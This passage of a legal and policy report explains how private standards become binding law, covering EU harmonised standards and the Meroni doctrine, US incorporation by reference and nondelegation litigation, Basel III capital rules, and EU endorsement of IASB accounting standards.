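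The member states have more influence once the Commission has cited a standard, because a qualified majority of them can then block its draft decision on a formal objection. Before citation, the Commission must take the utmost account of their committee's opinion but may depart from it. Consumers, manufacturers and trade unions cannot lodge a formal objection themselves and must persuade a government or the Parliament to do so.

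The Commission is much closer to a forum in Bovens's sense than the ministry in the oven example is. CENELEC must keep the Commission informed about the work and report to it every year, and the Commission can withhold or withdraw the standard's legal effect. But unlike an outside judge, the Commission has reasons to accept a mediocre text. It asked for the standard, it usually needs the text before the legislation starts to apply, and a refusal leaves manufacturers without the guidance they expected.

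### James Elliott and the status of a cited standard

A dispute over a youth centre in Ballymun, Dublin, settled much of this law. James Elliott Construction had bought crushed stone from Irish Asphalt to lay beneath the building's floors. After the work ended, cracks in the floors and ceilings made the building unusable. The builder accepted responsibility, spent 1.5 million euros on repairs and in 2008 sought compensation from Irish Asphalt.

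In 2011 the Irish High Court found that the stone contained pyrite, a mineral of iron and sulphur that can swell when exposed to air and moisture. Tests on samples from the building showed that the stone did not meet the Irish version of EN 13242, the European standard for such material, particularly in its sulphur content. The supplier had therefore broken its contract, which under Irish law included an implied promise that the goods were of merchantable quality and fit for their purpose.

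In July 1998 the Commission asked CEN to write EN 13242. CEN approved the text in September 2002, and the citation followed in March 2003. Because of this history, Irish Asphalt could argue that under EU law only the tests named in the standard could prove a breach, and that Irish judges had to presume that stone made to the standard was fit for use. The Irish Supreme Court rejected the appeal on Irish law in December 2014 and referred the European questions to the Court of Justice, which interprets EU law for national judges under Article 267 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The Court can interpret only EU law, so it had to decide whether a text written by a private association counted as EU law.

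In *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016), the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that a harmonised standard "forms part of EU law" once the Commission has published its reference, because authorities use the standard to decide whether a product is legally presumed to conform with EU legislation. The Court held that the standard had legal effects even though a manufacturer could prove conformity by other means. It also relied on earlier rulings in which it had interpreted non-binding measures, and measures by bodies that were not EU institutions, because those measures implemented EU law.

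The Court of Justice's answers on the contract went against Irish Asphalt. The court reasoned that the construction directive governed access to the market, and that the presumption existed only to let products circulate freely. The presumption did not control how an Irish court should establish a breach of contract, or require it to treat the stone as merchantable. A seller can therefore be allowed to sell a product and still owe the buyer compensation for it.

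The passage with the largest consequences concerned supervision. The Court of Justice explained that a private text could be part of EU law because its development was a necessary implementing measure, strictly governed by the directive's essential requirements and "initiated, managed and monitored by the Commission". The Court noted that, under the 1998 request, the Commission had defined the product families and the characteristics to cover, had to approve CEN's work programme and analyse any proposed additions, received annual progress reports with the latest drafts, and had to confirm that the final drafts complied before it cited them. The Court also pointed to the Commission's lawsuits against member states, including one that Germany had lost in 2014 after imposing extra requirements on building products that harmonised standards already covered.

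The judgment did not order the Commission to supervise more closely. But if a private text owes its legal status partly to the Commission's supervision, a Commission that approves drafts with little scrutiny undermines the status of every standard it cites. Officials drew that conclusion, tightened the assessment of drafts and, from late 2018, cited standards in formal implementing decisions instead of simple notices. Van Cleynenbreugel and Demoulin (2017), in *The EP's 'European Standards' Resolution in the wake of James Elliott Construction*, report that the European Parliament had also called for more control and accountability in July 2017. They add that only three years before they wrote, people regarded the non-binding nature of standards as self-evident.

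Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling reaches. Cuccuru, in *The Public and Private Sides of Harmonized Standards*, thinks it opens the way for European judges to become more involved in technical standardisation. The *Legal opinion on the European system of harmonised standards* (2024), by contrast, argues that the phrase "part of Union law" relates only to the Court's jurisdiction under Article 267. On that reading, a judge may explain what a standard means, but the standard does not become law for any other purpose. The narrow reading has been hard to maintain since March 2024, when the Court repeated the phrase in a case that had not come to it under Article 267. The case concerned public access to documents, and the Court held that citizens must be able to consult such standards.

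### The Meroni doctrine

If a cited standard is part of EU law, a private association has written some of that law. *Meroni v High Authority* (1958) limits how far EU institutions can let others exercise their powers. In that case, an Italian steel company challenged charges under a scheme to even out the price of scrap metal. The High Authority, the Commission's forerunner for coal and steel, had left two bodies under Belgian private law to run the scheme.

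The Court annulled the charge. It held that an institution cannot delegate wider powers than it has itself, or release the delegate from duties that would bind the institution, such as giving reasons for decisions. It may delegate only clearly defined executive powers, and it must be able to review their use strictly against objective criteria it has set. It may not delegate discretion wide enough to amount to making policy, because the delegate's choices would then replace its own and responsibility would shift to a body that is not accountable under the treaties. In 2014 the Court took a more relaxed view of powers given to the EU's financial markets agency, but it stressed that the agency was a public body created by EU legislators, which CEN and CENELEC are not.

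Those who think the standards system breaches *Meroni* point first to its legal effects. A cited standard determines which products enjoy free movement, and member states may not ask for more. The essential requirements are often too vague to serve as objective criteria, so a committee that writes 65 °C into a standard is choosing a level of protection. The Commission has few engineers of its own and checks the standard from outside. Even EN 13242 required laboratories to measure sulphur by the method in another standard, which CEN had adopted without a mandate from the Commission.

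Defenders of the system usually reply that nobody has delegated anything. Associations of engineers wrote standards long before the EU existed and need no public power to do so. CENELEC can refuse a request to write a standard, manufacturers can ignore the standard, and its legal effect comes from the legislation and the Commission's decision to cite it. Defenders also argue that any delegation would be of the controlled kind that *Meroni* allows. The Advocate General, the Court's independent adviser, took roughly this second view in his opinion on the James Elliott case, describing a controlled delegation to a private body. Medzmariashvili, in *Opening the ECJ's Door to Harmonised European Standards*, expected that the Court would create "a New Approach to the New Approach" if it followed the Advocate General.

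These two defences conflict, because the claim that CENELEC merely exercises a private freedom is most convincing when the Commission has little involvement, whereas the claim of controlled delegation requires close supervision. The 2016 judgment does not mention *Meroni*, but its emphasis on supervision favours the second defence. No EU court has found that the system breaches the doctrine.

How well that defence works depends on how precise the Commission's requests are. If a request states a tolerable number of burns, the committee has only an executive task, and an assessor can check the standard against that number, but if it asks only for safe walls, the assessor has no criterion to apply. The doctrine therefore gives the Commission a reason to write more precise requests, even if judges never strike down a standard because the request was vague. However, writing precise requests takes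 expertise that officials were not meant to need under the New Approach.

### The 2025 evaluation and the proposed revision

The European Commission's *Executive summary of the evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012*, published in June 2025, calls the Regulation moderately effective at speeding up standards and at bringing in small firms and civil society, though these participants often have limited influence. A harmonised standard still takes six years on average, three of them for drafting and reaching consensus. Most harmonised standards in the *Official Journal* are more than five years old.

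The evaluation attributes part of the delay to the case law. After the rulings, the Commission introduced controls that often found quality problems in drafts. The evaluation describes these controls as necessary but burdensome, and the formal objection procedure as too long and cumbersome. Another cause is that the Commission can send requests only to CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, which may have little incentive to change how they work, and it has few alternatives when they deliver late. The evaluation also suggests that the Regulation's benefits exceed its costs. This finding deserves some caution because the Commission was assessing its own system and acknowledges that it lacked solid data on costs.

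For urgent cases, legislators had already begun to provide an alternative called common specifications. The Commission adopts these technical requirements, usually when no adequate harmonised standard exists, and they carry the same presumption of conformity. They avoid the *Meroni* problem because a public institution writes and signs the text, but they bring back the difficulty that led ministers to the New Approach in 1985. In 2025 the Commission proposed adding this option to many more product laws. Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) warned in *Common Specifications* that doing so before the Regulation was reformed risked fragmentation and uncertainty.

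The Commission presented that reform on 6 October 2026, as a new regulation that would repeal the old one. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* and Eunews' *Technical standards for businesses* (2026) describe these main changes:

- The Commission would set binding deadlines and follow progress on a digital platform, with the aim of cutting the average time from six years to four.
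- It could send requests to other standards bodies where the need is urgent or highly specialised.
- The law would clarify when common specifications may stand in for a missing standard, and would let firms use interim results of the drafting work to support a claim of conformity.
- Standards bodies would have stronger duties to include small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities, and new duties of transparency and accountability.
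- Anyone could read harmonised standards free of charge in dedicated repositories.

The Commission estimates that firms would save 300 million euros a year in compliance costs. It also wants an expert centre to steer the EU's work on standards. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026), an analysis for the open-technology group OpenForum Europe, lists a Chief Standardisation Officer among the proposals.

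Saving two years will be difficult without weakening some check. The time has to come from the three years in which committee members debate and reach consensus, or from the other three, in which the Commission's work includes preparing the request and examining the result. A shorter drafting period favours participants who can send full-time staff, and a shorter examination weakens the supervision the Court relied on in 2016. Better requests and digital tools could save some of the time, and the evaluation lists poor communication and slow adoption of such tools among the causes of delay.

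Allowing the Commission to request standards from other bodies also changes the argument over delegation. CEN and CENELEC work through national members, so each delegation can at least be traced to a national body that its government has notified to the Commission. A specialised industry consortium may have no such members, so its authority would depend more on what the Commission requests and how carefully it checks the resulting standard.

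Interest groups have mostly welcomed the reform in principle and pressed for changes. Before the proposal appeared, Orgalim, which represents Europe's technology manufacturers, had asked for a smoother procedure for formal objections and no penalties for delays in drafting. ANEC insisted that faster procedures must not weaken inclusiveness and that the Commission should keep final responsibility for whether a standard complies with EU law and the Charter of Fundamental Rights. In December 2026, Small Business Standards' *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), from three small-business organisations, called for stronger representation of smaller firms. The 2012 Regulation continues to apply until the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopt the proposal.

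## How United States law adopts private standards

Under the European system, a manufacturer can decline a cited standard and prove in another way that its product is safe. American agencies often remove that option by making a voluntary standard part of a technical regulation, which is mandatory. They do this through incorporation by reference, which makes an outside document part of the law by naming it instead of reprinting it. If an American agency incorporated the oven standard from the earlier example, a maker whose oven reached 70 °C would be breaking the law even if its own analysis showed that the oven was safe.

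### Approval and availability

Federal agencies must publish their rules in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily gazette, and generally cannot enforce an unpublished rule against someone who did not know about it. Under the Freedom of Information Act of 1966, an outside document that a rule incorporates by reference counts as published if it is "reasonably available" to the people affected and the Director of the Federal Register approves the incorporation.

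The Director's conditions are in part 51 of title 1 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the official compilation of agency rules. According to eCFR's *How does an agency request approval?*, an agency proposing a rule must summarise the document and explain how interested people can obtain it, or what the agency did to make it available. The Director then approves the proposal informally or returns it. Before issuing the final rule, the agency makes a formal request, supplies a copy of the document and repeats the explanation. The regulation must identify the document precisely, including its date and edition.

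The Director's checks cover form and access, not whether 65 °C is the right limit for an oven wall. The agency has to justify that limit, usually after publishing a draft and inviting comments.

Nobody has defined "reasonably available" precisely. In 2012 Peter Strauss, a law professor at Columbia University, petitioned for a definition on behalf of a group that wanted free access online, and he complained that officials seemed hostile to the request (Strauss 2012). The Office of the Federal Register responded with a rule, *Incorporation by Reference* (2014), that requires agencies to describe their efforts to make standards available but sets no maximum price. An agency can therefore incorporate a standard that costs hundreds of dollars, and the publisher may claim copyright in it.

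### Fixed and moving references

A static reference adopts one edition of a document, while a dynamic reference also adopts the standards body's later revisions. Part 51 allows agencies to use only static references. Incorporation covers the approved edition, and "future amendments or revisions of the publication are not included" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2018). If the agency adopted the oven committee's limit of 65 °C and the committee later lowered it to 60 °C, the legal limit would stay at 65 °C until the agency amended its rule.

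Adopting a fixed edition of a standard protects people from rules that change without notice, but the law can fall far behind current standards. In 1971 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began adopting existing consensus standards under a law that let it skip public comment for two years. It adopted many trivial provisions, including one on the shape of toilet seats, and in 1978 it repealed about 900 of them. Others stayed in force long after committees had replaced them. OSHA usually deals with this by not penalizing employers who follow a newer edition that protects workers equally well.

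Part 51 does not bind Congress, which has sometimes written dynamic references into statutes. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, a drug listed in the *United States Pharmacopeia*, which a private non-profit organisation publishes, must meet that book's standards of strength, quality and purity or state on its label how it differs. The act also covers later supplements to the book. If one of the book's tests is inadequate and the organisation fails to correct it within a reasonable time, the government can write its own.

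In 2008, Congress made ASTM F963, a toy safety standard from the private body ASTM International, mandatory. When ASTM revises the standard, it notifies the Consumer Product Safety Commission, and the new version automatically becomes law after 180 days unless the Commission finds within 90 days that the change does not improve safety.

### The preference for consensus standards

The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995, which took effect in 1996, requires federal agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies unless doing so would be unlawful or impractical. An agency that writes its own standards instead must send its reasons to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the President. The National Institute of Standards and Technology coordinates agencies' use of consensus standards.

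The Office of Management and Budget's *OMB Circular A-119* (2016) explains how agencies should apply the act. It replaced a version from 1998, and Weiss, in *New Regulatory Policy Development*, attributes the revision partly to developments in trade, technology and regulatory policy since then. The circular lists five qualities of a voluntary consensus process:

- **Openness.** Interested parties can take part on non-discriminatory terms.
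- **Balance.** A broad range of parties is meaningfully involved, and no single interest dominates.
- **Due process.** Participants get adequate notice of meetings, time to review drafts, access to each other's objections and a fair way of resolving conflicts.
- **Appeals.** Someone impartial hears complaints that the body broke its procedures.
- **Consensus.** The body seeks general agreement and considers objections fairly.

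The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private organisation that accredits American standards developers, has similar requirements. The Essential Patent Blog reported that, while OMB was still revising the circular, ANSI said the proposed definitions were slightly less inclusive than its own. A developer that met ANSI's requirements would therefore meet OMB's, but the reverse might not be true.

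The five qualities overlap with the WTO's six principles but include an appeals process, which the WTO principles do not mention. An American committee can have all five qualities without meeting the WTO test for an international body. An agency that incorporates a purely American standard may therefore satisfy OMB and still have to explain to trading partners why it did not use an international one.

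The circular has limited practical force. Agencies judge for themselves whether a body has the five qualities, and OMB did not intend the policy to give outsiders new grounds to sue. The circular also lets agencies use standards from bodies that lack these qualities, such as industry consortia, when those standards suit the purpose better. The five qualities concern only how a committee reaches its decision, not whether the resulting standard is good.

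### Recognition, lawsuits and company accounts

Some laws give private standards a weaker legal effect than incorporation does. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a list of recognised standards for medical devices, under a power Congress gave it in 1997. A company that wants to sell an infusion pump can declare that it meets a listed standard on electrical safety, and the FDA will generally accept the declaration in place of full test data on that point. The company may instead submit other evidence. The FDA can recognise all or part of a standard and can withdraw recognition. Since 2016, anyone has been able to propose a standard for recognition and receive a reasoned answer within 60 days.

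FDA recognition of a standard is the closest American counterpart to citation in the *Official Journal*. A manufacturer's declaration that its device conforms to a recognised standard supports only one part of an application, and FDA staff still decide whether the device may go on sale. They recognise particular editions, so a committee cannot change what the FDA accepts merely by revising its standard.

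Courts can give weight to a standard even when no agency has acted on it. When someone hurt by a product sues the maker for negligence (a failure to take reasonable care), many courts let the jury consider industry standards as evidence of what reasonable care required. In *McComish v. DeSoi* (1964), the New Jersey Supreme Court allowed safety codes without legal force as such evidence. If a parent sued over a burn from an oven surface at 70 °C, an industry standard with a 65 °C limit would help the parent's case without settling it.

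A maker who meets the standard can still lose. In the leading case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radios missed the weather warnings and lost their coal barges in a storm off the New Jersey coast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable because a whole industry may lag behind what prudence requires. A jury could likewise decide that a maker who met the 65 °C limit should have spent another €9 per oven to reach 55 °C. The jury would be reconsidering the committee's choice, but only for one defendant and after someone had been hurt.

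The law gives private standards much stronger recognition in company accounting. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale of shares and bonds, has had statutory power over the accounts of listed companies since the 1930s. It has mostly left the rules to private bodies, and since 1973 has relied on the seven-member Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB). FASB's standards are the main source of generally accepted accounting principles. The SEC presumes that accounts which depart from these principles are misleading, even if a footnote explains the departure.

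After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress set conditions in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to recognize a standard-setter's accounting rules. The standard-setter must be a private body that decides by majority vote, and most of its trustees must have had no recent ties to an accounting firm. Listed companies fund it through a compulsory fee, so it does not depend on donations from the firms it affects. The SEC confirmed in 2003 that the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) met the conditions.

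The reference is dynamic in practice, because a new FASB standard takes effect without an SEC vote. But the SEC can overrule FASB. In 1977 FASB told oil and gas companies to charge the cost of dry wells against profits immediately. Smaller producers, which had been spreading that cost over many years, protested that investors would desert them. In 1978 the SEC refused to impose the single method, and FASB suspended its requirement the next year. The SEC is also a forum in Bovens's sense, because it reviews FASB's budget annually and can question its work. The oil and gas case shows the drawback of such control, since companies that disliked the standard could also lobby the SEC.

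### The constitutional limit

The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress. Congress may let agencies fill in details if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide them, but the Supreme Court has been more suspicious of giving power to private parties. The rule against doing so, the private nondelegation doctrine, began with *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936). A 1935 statute let the producers of more than two thirds of the country's coal agree on maximum working hours with representatives of more than half the miners, and the agreement bound the rest of the industry. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because it gave power to people whose interests were often opposed to those of the competitors they bound.

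Congress tried again in 1937 with a law that let boards of coal producers propose minimum prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or change. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940). The boards functioned "subordinately" to the commission and under its "pervasive surveillance and authority", phrases that *The Fifth Circuit's Holding in National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association* (2025) treats as central to current doctrine.

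Courts may treat a body that looks private as part of the government when deciding whether Congress can give it power to set standards. In 2008 Congress told Amtrak, the national passenger railway, to write performance standards for its trains together with the Federal Railroad Administration. Freight companies, whose tracks Amtrak uses, faced investigation if its trains ran late. They argued that Amtrak was a private company regulating its own industry. In *Department of Transportation v. Association of American Railroads* (2015), the Supreme Court disagreed, because the government owned most of Amtrak's stock, appointed most of its board, set its goals and subsidised it. The dispute then turned to other objections, including one to a clause that let an arbitrator impose standards if Amtrak and the agency could not agree. In 2018 a federal appeals court removed that clause and kept the rest,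 because the agency could then refuse any standard.

*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) concerned a clearly private body. Telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidises service for poor households, rural areas, schools and libraries. A non-profit company estimates the fund's needs each quarter, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the estimates to set the companies' payments. If the FCC does nothing for 14 days, the figures take effect. The Court upheld the scheme by six votes to three, finding that the non-profit company advised and calculated under FCC rules while the FCC made the decisions.

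### The horse-racing cases

The hardest current test concerns the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private non-profit corporation in Kentucky. The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act of 2020 created it to write and enforce national rules on racetrack safety and doping, under the oversight of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC had to approve any rule "consistent" with the act and the FTC's own regulations, even if it disagreed with the policy, as the challengers stress in Pacific Legal Foundation's *Walmsley v. FTC* (2024).

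In November 2022 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had too little power over the rules of the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private body. Within weeks, Congress gave the FTC power to "abrogate, add to, and modify" those rules. FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026), a law firm's account of the litigation, reports that all three appeals courts that have considered the amended rulemaking system have accepted it. The courts still disagree about enforcement.

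The Authority investigates trainers, issues subpoenas, searches premises and imposes fines and suspensions. A trainer can have an administrative judge reconsider the case and then ask the FTC and a court for review, but these appeals do not automatically pause the sanction. In December 2025 the Sixth Circuit upheld the system for a second time. Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton wrote that the Authority "lacks the final say", according to Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025). On this view, the FTC can control enforcement through its power over the rules, for example by requiring the Authority to get permission before a search.

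The Fifth Circuit (2026) reached the opposite conclusion on 11 June, and held that *Consumers' Research* did not affect its reasoning. The court reasoned that reviewing a fine afterwards does not put the FTC in charge of the search that led to it. It also rejected a comparison with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that polices stockbrokers. The SEC can enforce FINRA's rules itself, remove its directors and withdraw its registration, but the FTC has none of these powers over the Authority.

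The Sixth Circuit relies on a power that the FTC may never use, as all three courts did when they accepted the amended rulemaking system. Still, one reason to treat enforcement differently is that the FTC can replace a bad rule for future races but cannot undo a search or give back a racing season that a trainer lost to a suspension.

The Supreme Court may have to resolve the conflict. Oklahoma and other states petitioned it on 15 May 2026, according to the docket in *Oklahoma v. United States* (2026), and the Authority responded on 28 August. The Fifth Circuit has put its own ruling on hold, so the act remains in force in most of the country, but other litigation has blocked it in Louisiana and West Virginia. The Eighth Circuit, which upheld the act in 2024, had not issued its new decision by the summer.

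### Proposing and deciding

The cases support a rule that a private body may propose standards if a public body decides whether to adopt them. It is less clear how much the public body must do.

| Arrangement | Public act needed before the text binds | Public power afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Agency incorporates a fixed edition | Agency adopts it by regulation | Amend or repeal the regulation |
| Toy safety standard | None, but the Commission has 90 days to object | Issue stricter rules |
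| FASB accounting standard | None | SEC can overrule it or withdraw recognition |
| Horse-racing rule | FTC must approve it if consistent with the act | FTC can change or cancel it |

Incorporating a fixed edition meets the rule most easily, because officials adopt a text they can read in advance. FASB's role is more open to challenge but still fairly secure, since the SEC has full authority over accounting and enforces the standards itself. The toy standard is more vulnerable. The Consumer Product Safety Commission may block a revision only if the revision fails to improve safety, so it must accept one that improves safety slightly at great expense. That resembles the limited review the Fifth Circuit rejected in 2022, although Congress chose the original standard and the Commission keeps some power to write its own rules. The FCC's practice of approving figures by staying silent for 14 days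 is easier to defend, because the figures are estimates, not policy.

The Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* objects that the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority's rules remain binding until the FTC chooses to act. Cato, a libertarian research group, concludes that the Authority's directors are federal officers and should have been appointed as such. The Fifth Circuit rejected that claim because the Authority is private. But the objection about the FTC identifies a real gap, since a court can confirm that an agency has the power to overrule a private body without asking whether it has the staff or the will to do so.

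American law differs most from the *Meroni* doctrine in asking who makes the final decision, whereas European judges ask how much discretion the private body has and object if it makes policy. In the United States, the oven committee may decide how many burns are acceptable as long as an agency adopts its answer. The agency must then defend that answer in public. If a consumer group had objected during the comment period that 65 °C was too hot for toddlers, officials would have had to give their own reason for the limit, not just cite the committee's consensus.

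## How banking, accounting and anti-money-laundering standards become binding

The Basel Committee, the IASB and the FATF set international standards on bank capital, company accounts and money laundering, but they depend on public authorities to turn those standards into law. No treaty obliges governments to adopt them, so no tribunal like the WTO's can hear a complaint that a country has ignored them. Banking supervisors adopt the Basel standards because they have promised each other to, and the EU has a standing procedure for adopting accounting standards. Many countries adopt the FATF's rules because they fear losing foreign money.

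### Bank capital

Capital is the part of a bank's funding, mostly shareholders' money, that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The Basel Committee's 45 member institutions, from 28 jurisdictions, agree on how much capital banks need. Under the Committee's *Charter*, they decide by consensus and their decisions have no legal force, but members commit to putting the standards into domestic law by an agreed date and to letting other members review the result. The standards are minimums, so a country may be stricter.

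The Committee has to consult the public on every draft standard, normally for 90 days, and usually publishes the comments. It answers to a group of central bank governors and heads of supervision, whose endorsement it seeks for major decisions. This group resembles a forum in Bovens's sense, but its members are largely the superiors of the officials who sit on the Committee, and it includes no representatives of parliaments or bank customers.

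How the text becomes law depends on the jurisdiction. In the United States, the three federal agencies that write the capital rules are members of the Basel Committee, and they publish a draft and invite comments as they would for any other regulation. In the EU, the Parliament and the Council legislate, and neither made any commitment in the Basel negotiations.

Since 2012, teams of supervisors from other countries have checked each member's rules against the standards, and the Committee has published a grade on a four-step scale. In December 2014 it graded the EU "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest grade, partly because EU law exempted banks' derivative trades with most non-financial companies from a capital charge. The EU kept the exemption. A poor grade carries no penalty, though it can embarrass a supervisor and worry investors. Countries outside the Committee face other pressures.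 The IMF and the World Bank assess bank supervision against the Committee's principles, and a foreign supervisor may ask about a bank's home rules before letting it open a branch.

### The final Basel III rules

The Committee completed Basel III, its response to the financial crisis of 2007–09, in December 2017. Large banks may use their own statistical models to estimate how risky their assets are, and a bank whose model underestimates the risk needs less capital. The 2017 package therefore added an output floor, which stops a bank's modelled risk-weighted assets (assets counted in proportion to their risk) from falling below 72.5 per cent of the figure given by the Committee's standard method. Suppose the standard method gives a bank €100 billion of risk-weighted assets and the bank's own models give €60 billion. With a capital requirement of 8 per cent, the bank would need €8 billion of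 capital under the standard method and €4.8 billion under its models. The floor raises the lower figure to €5.8 billion.

Members were supposed to apply the package from January 2022, but the Committee postponed the date by a year during the pandemic. The American agencies made their first proposal only in July 2023. According to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, the proposal would have raised capital requirements at large banks by about 20 per cent. Banks opposed it and persuaded Republicans and dozens of Democrats in Congress to press the Federal Reserve to reconsider. The dispute lasted into the next administration.

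On 19 March 2026 the agencies proposed a new package, which *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026), a memo by the law firm Simpson Thacher, calls a second full attempt at the 2017 framework. It would lower large banks' capital requirements by about 4.8 per cent. Michael Barr, who had led the 2023 plan and remained a governor of the Federal Reserve, opposed it as a risk to the financial system. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements* estimates that the package and other recent American rules together cut Tier 1 capital, the kind that absorbs losses first, by 5.6 to 7.9 per cent.

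Cutting American requirements does not by itself breach the Basel standard, since they exceeded the Basel minimum in places. According to RegAlert's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2026), the proposal would go further than Basel in one respect, by abolishing banks' internal models for credit and operational risk. But it omits the output floor, which Wilkes's *Europe's next chore* (2026) observes leaves the EU with difficult decisions. If the EU also dropped the floor, the effect would be larger there, because European banks would keep the credit models that the floor is meant to restrain.

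Late in 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told a House committee that she expected to finish the bank capital rule shortly (Capital, *Fed, banka sermayesi kurallarını yakında nihai hale getirmeyi planlıyor*). The group Better Markets had by then sued, accusing her of secretly meeting the heads of large banks about the proposal. The Federal Reserve responded that the suit was premature because the rules were still pending (Perera, 2026, *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature*).

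The EU has applied most of Basel III since January 2025 and is phasing in the floor until 2030. The exception is the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book, which sets how much capital banks must hold against losses on assets they trade. The Commission first postponed these rules for two years, the longest delay the law allowed. In June 2026 it adopted temporary adjustments for 2027 to 2029, including a multiplier that offsets the extra capital some banks would have needed (The Brussels Times, *EU adjusts Basel III rules to prevent market distortions for European banks*). The Parliament and the Council had up to six months to object.

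The Commission delayed the standard to see what the United States and Britain would do first, according to The Standard's *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards*. It did not claim that the standard was wrong. Wilkes (2026), in *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB*, reported that the Commission would also begin work on permanent changes so that European banks could compete on equal terms with American ones. In December 2026 that work was continuing, and dealers were asking for a new parameter that would recognise diversification across asset types.

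Nine years after the agreement, the Committee's text has shaped draft rules on both sides of the Atlantic but has not compelled either side to finish them. Each member has reason to keep its promise mainly while the others keep theirs, since a country that raises capital requirements alone puts its own banks at a disadvantage. The American reversal is hard to attribute to a legislature that was not party to the agreement, because the Federal Reserve took part in the 2017 consensus and changed its position when its leadership changed. People who want elected governments to control bank regulation may welcome that, but taxpayers in other countries had no vote in the election that led to the change, though they would share the cost of a crisis that began in the United States.

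### European endorsement of accounting standards

The IASB's standards determine, for example, whether a company must report a fall in the market price of its investments as a loss. Since 2005, a 2002 EU regulation has required companies listed on European stock exchanges to use the IASB standards that the EU has endorsed in their consolidated accounts. In the United States, domestic companies follow FASB's rules instead.

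Endorsement happens one standard or amendment at a time:

1. The European Financial Reporting Advisory Group (EFRAG), a private body of accounting experts, advises the Commission on whether the text meets the legal criteria. It must allow accounts to give a true and fair view, serve the European public good and produce information that is understandable, relevant, reliable and comparable.
2. A committee of member-state representatives votes on the Commission's proposal.
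3. The Parliament and the Council can object.
4. The Commission adopts the text as a regulation and prints it in full in the *Official Journal*.

An endorsed accounting standard is therefore ordinary EU law. A listed company has to follow it, whereas the oven maker can comply without using the cited standard. But public authorities examine each accounting standard before it becomes binding. The Commission can reject a standard or leave out parts of it, though the 2002 regulation does not let it add its own text.

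The Commission first left out part of a standard in November 2004, when it endorsed IAS 39, the standard on financial instruments, without two of its provisions. French banks had fought the standard, and President Jacques Chirac had written to the Commission about its effect on financial stability. One provision was an option to report any debt at market value, which would have let a failing bank book a profit when its own bonds lost value. The other restricted hedge accounting, which lets a company report a protective contract together with what it protects so that their gains and losses cancel out. Without that restriction, European banks could apply hedge accounting to current-account deposits.

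The IASB narrowed the market-value option in 2005, and the EU then endorsed the revised version. The hedging exemption is still available, and a small number of banks use it. The 2004 carve-out showed that endorsement was a real check on the IASB, since the Commission changed the content of the law over the IASB's objections. It also meant that European governments could later threaten another carve-out.

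### October 2008

IAS 39 required banks to report trading assets at market prices and prohibited them from moving those assets into categories reported at cost. American rules allowed such moves in rare circumstances. When prices collapsed in the autumn of 2008, European ministers argued that the stricter rule put their banks at a disadvantage.

- **7 October.** EU finance ministers asked for a change.
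- **13 October.** The IASB issued an amendment that allowed reclassification. The Philippine Star (2008), carrying a briefing by the accounting firm KPMG, reports that the Board took about a week and published no draft for comment.
- **14 October.** EFRAG recommended endorsement, also without consulting the public, after its own supervisory board gave permission (EFRAG's *IAS 39 and IFRS 7 Amendments*).
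- **15 October.** The member states' committee approved the amendment unanimously, as IAS Plus' *EC Declaration on IAS 39 and IFRS 7* (2008) records, and the Commission adopted it the same day.

Under the old rule, a bank holding a bond worth €95 on 1 July and €70 at the end of September would have reported a loss of €25 for the quarter. The amendment let it reclassify the bond as of 1 July with €95 as its new cost, which kept the loss out of its profits unless the bank concluded that the borrower might not pay. The audit firm Mazars' study *Widespread use of the amendment to IAS 39 on reclassification* found that 11 of 12 European banks used the change and avoided losses of €13.5 billion. Across a wider group of 219 banks, only about a third made extensive use of it.

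David Tweedie, then chair of the IASB, told British MPs the following month that the Commission had been ready to act on its own. Because the obstacle was a prohibition, the Commission could have removed it by deleting a paragraph, as it had done in 2004. The IASB chose to make a narrower change itself rather than accept a wider European one. At the end of October, IAS Plus' *EC asks IASB to amend IAS 39* (2008) reported that the Commission wanted three further matters settled in time for the year-end accounts.

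The IASB had good reasons to act quickly, because ministers with an electoral mandate had asked for the change in an emergency and American banks already had the same freedom. But investors, who rely on the accounts and had an interest in seeing the losses, had no chance to comment. The amendment also changed the rules for every other country that used the IASB's standards, although only EU governments had asked for it.

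### Trustees, Monitoring Board and handbook

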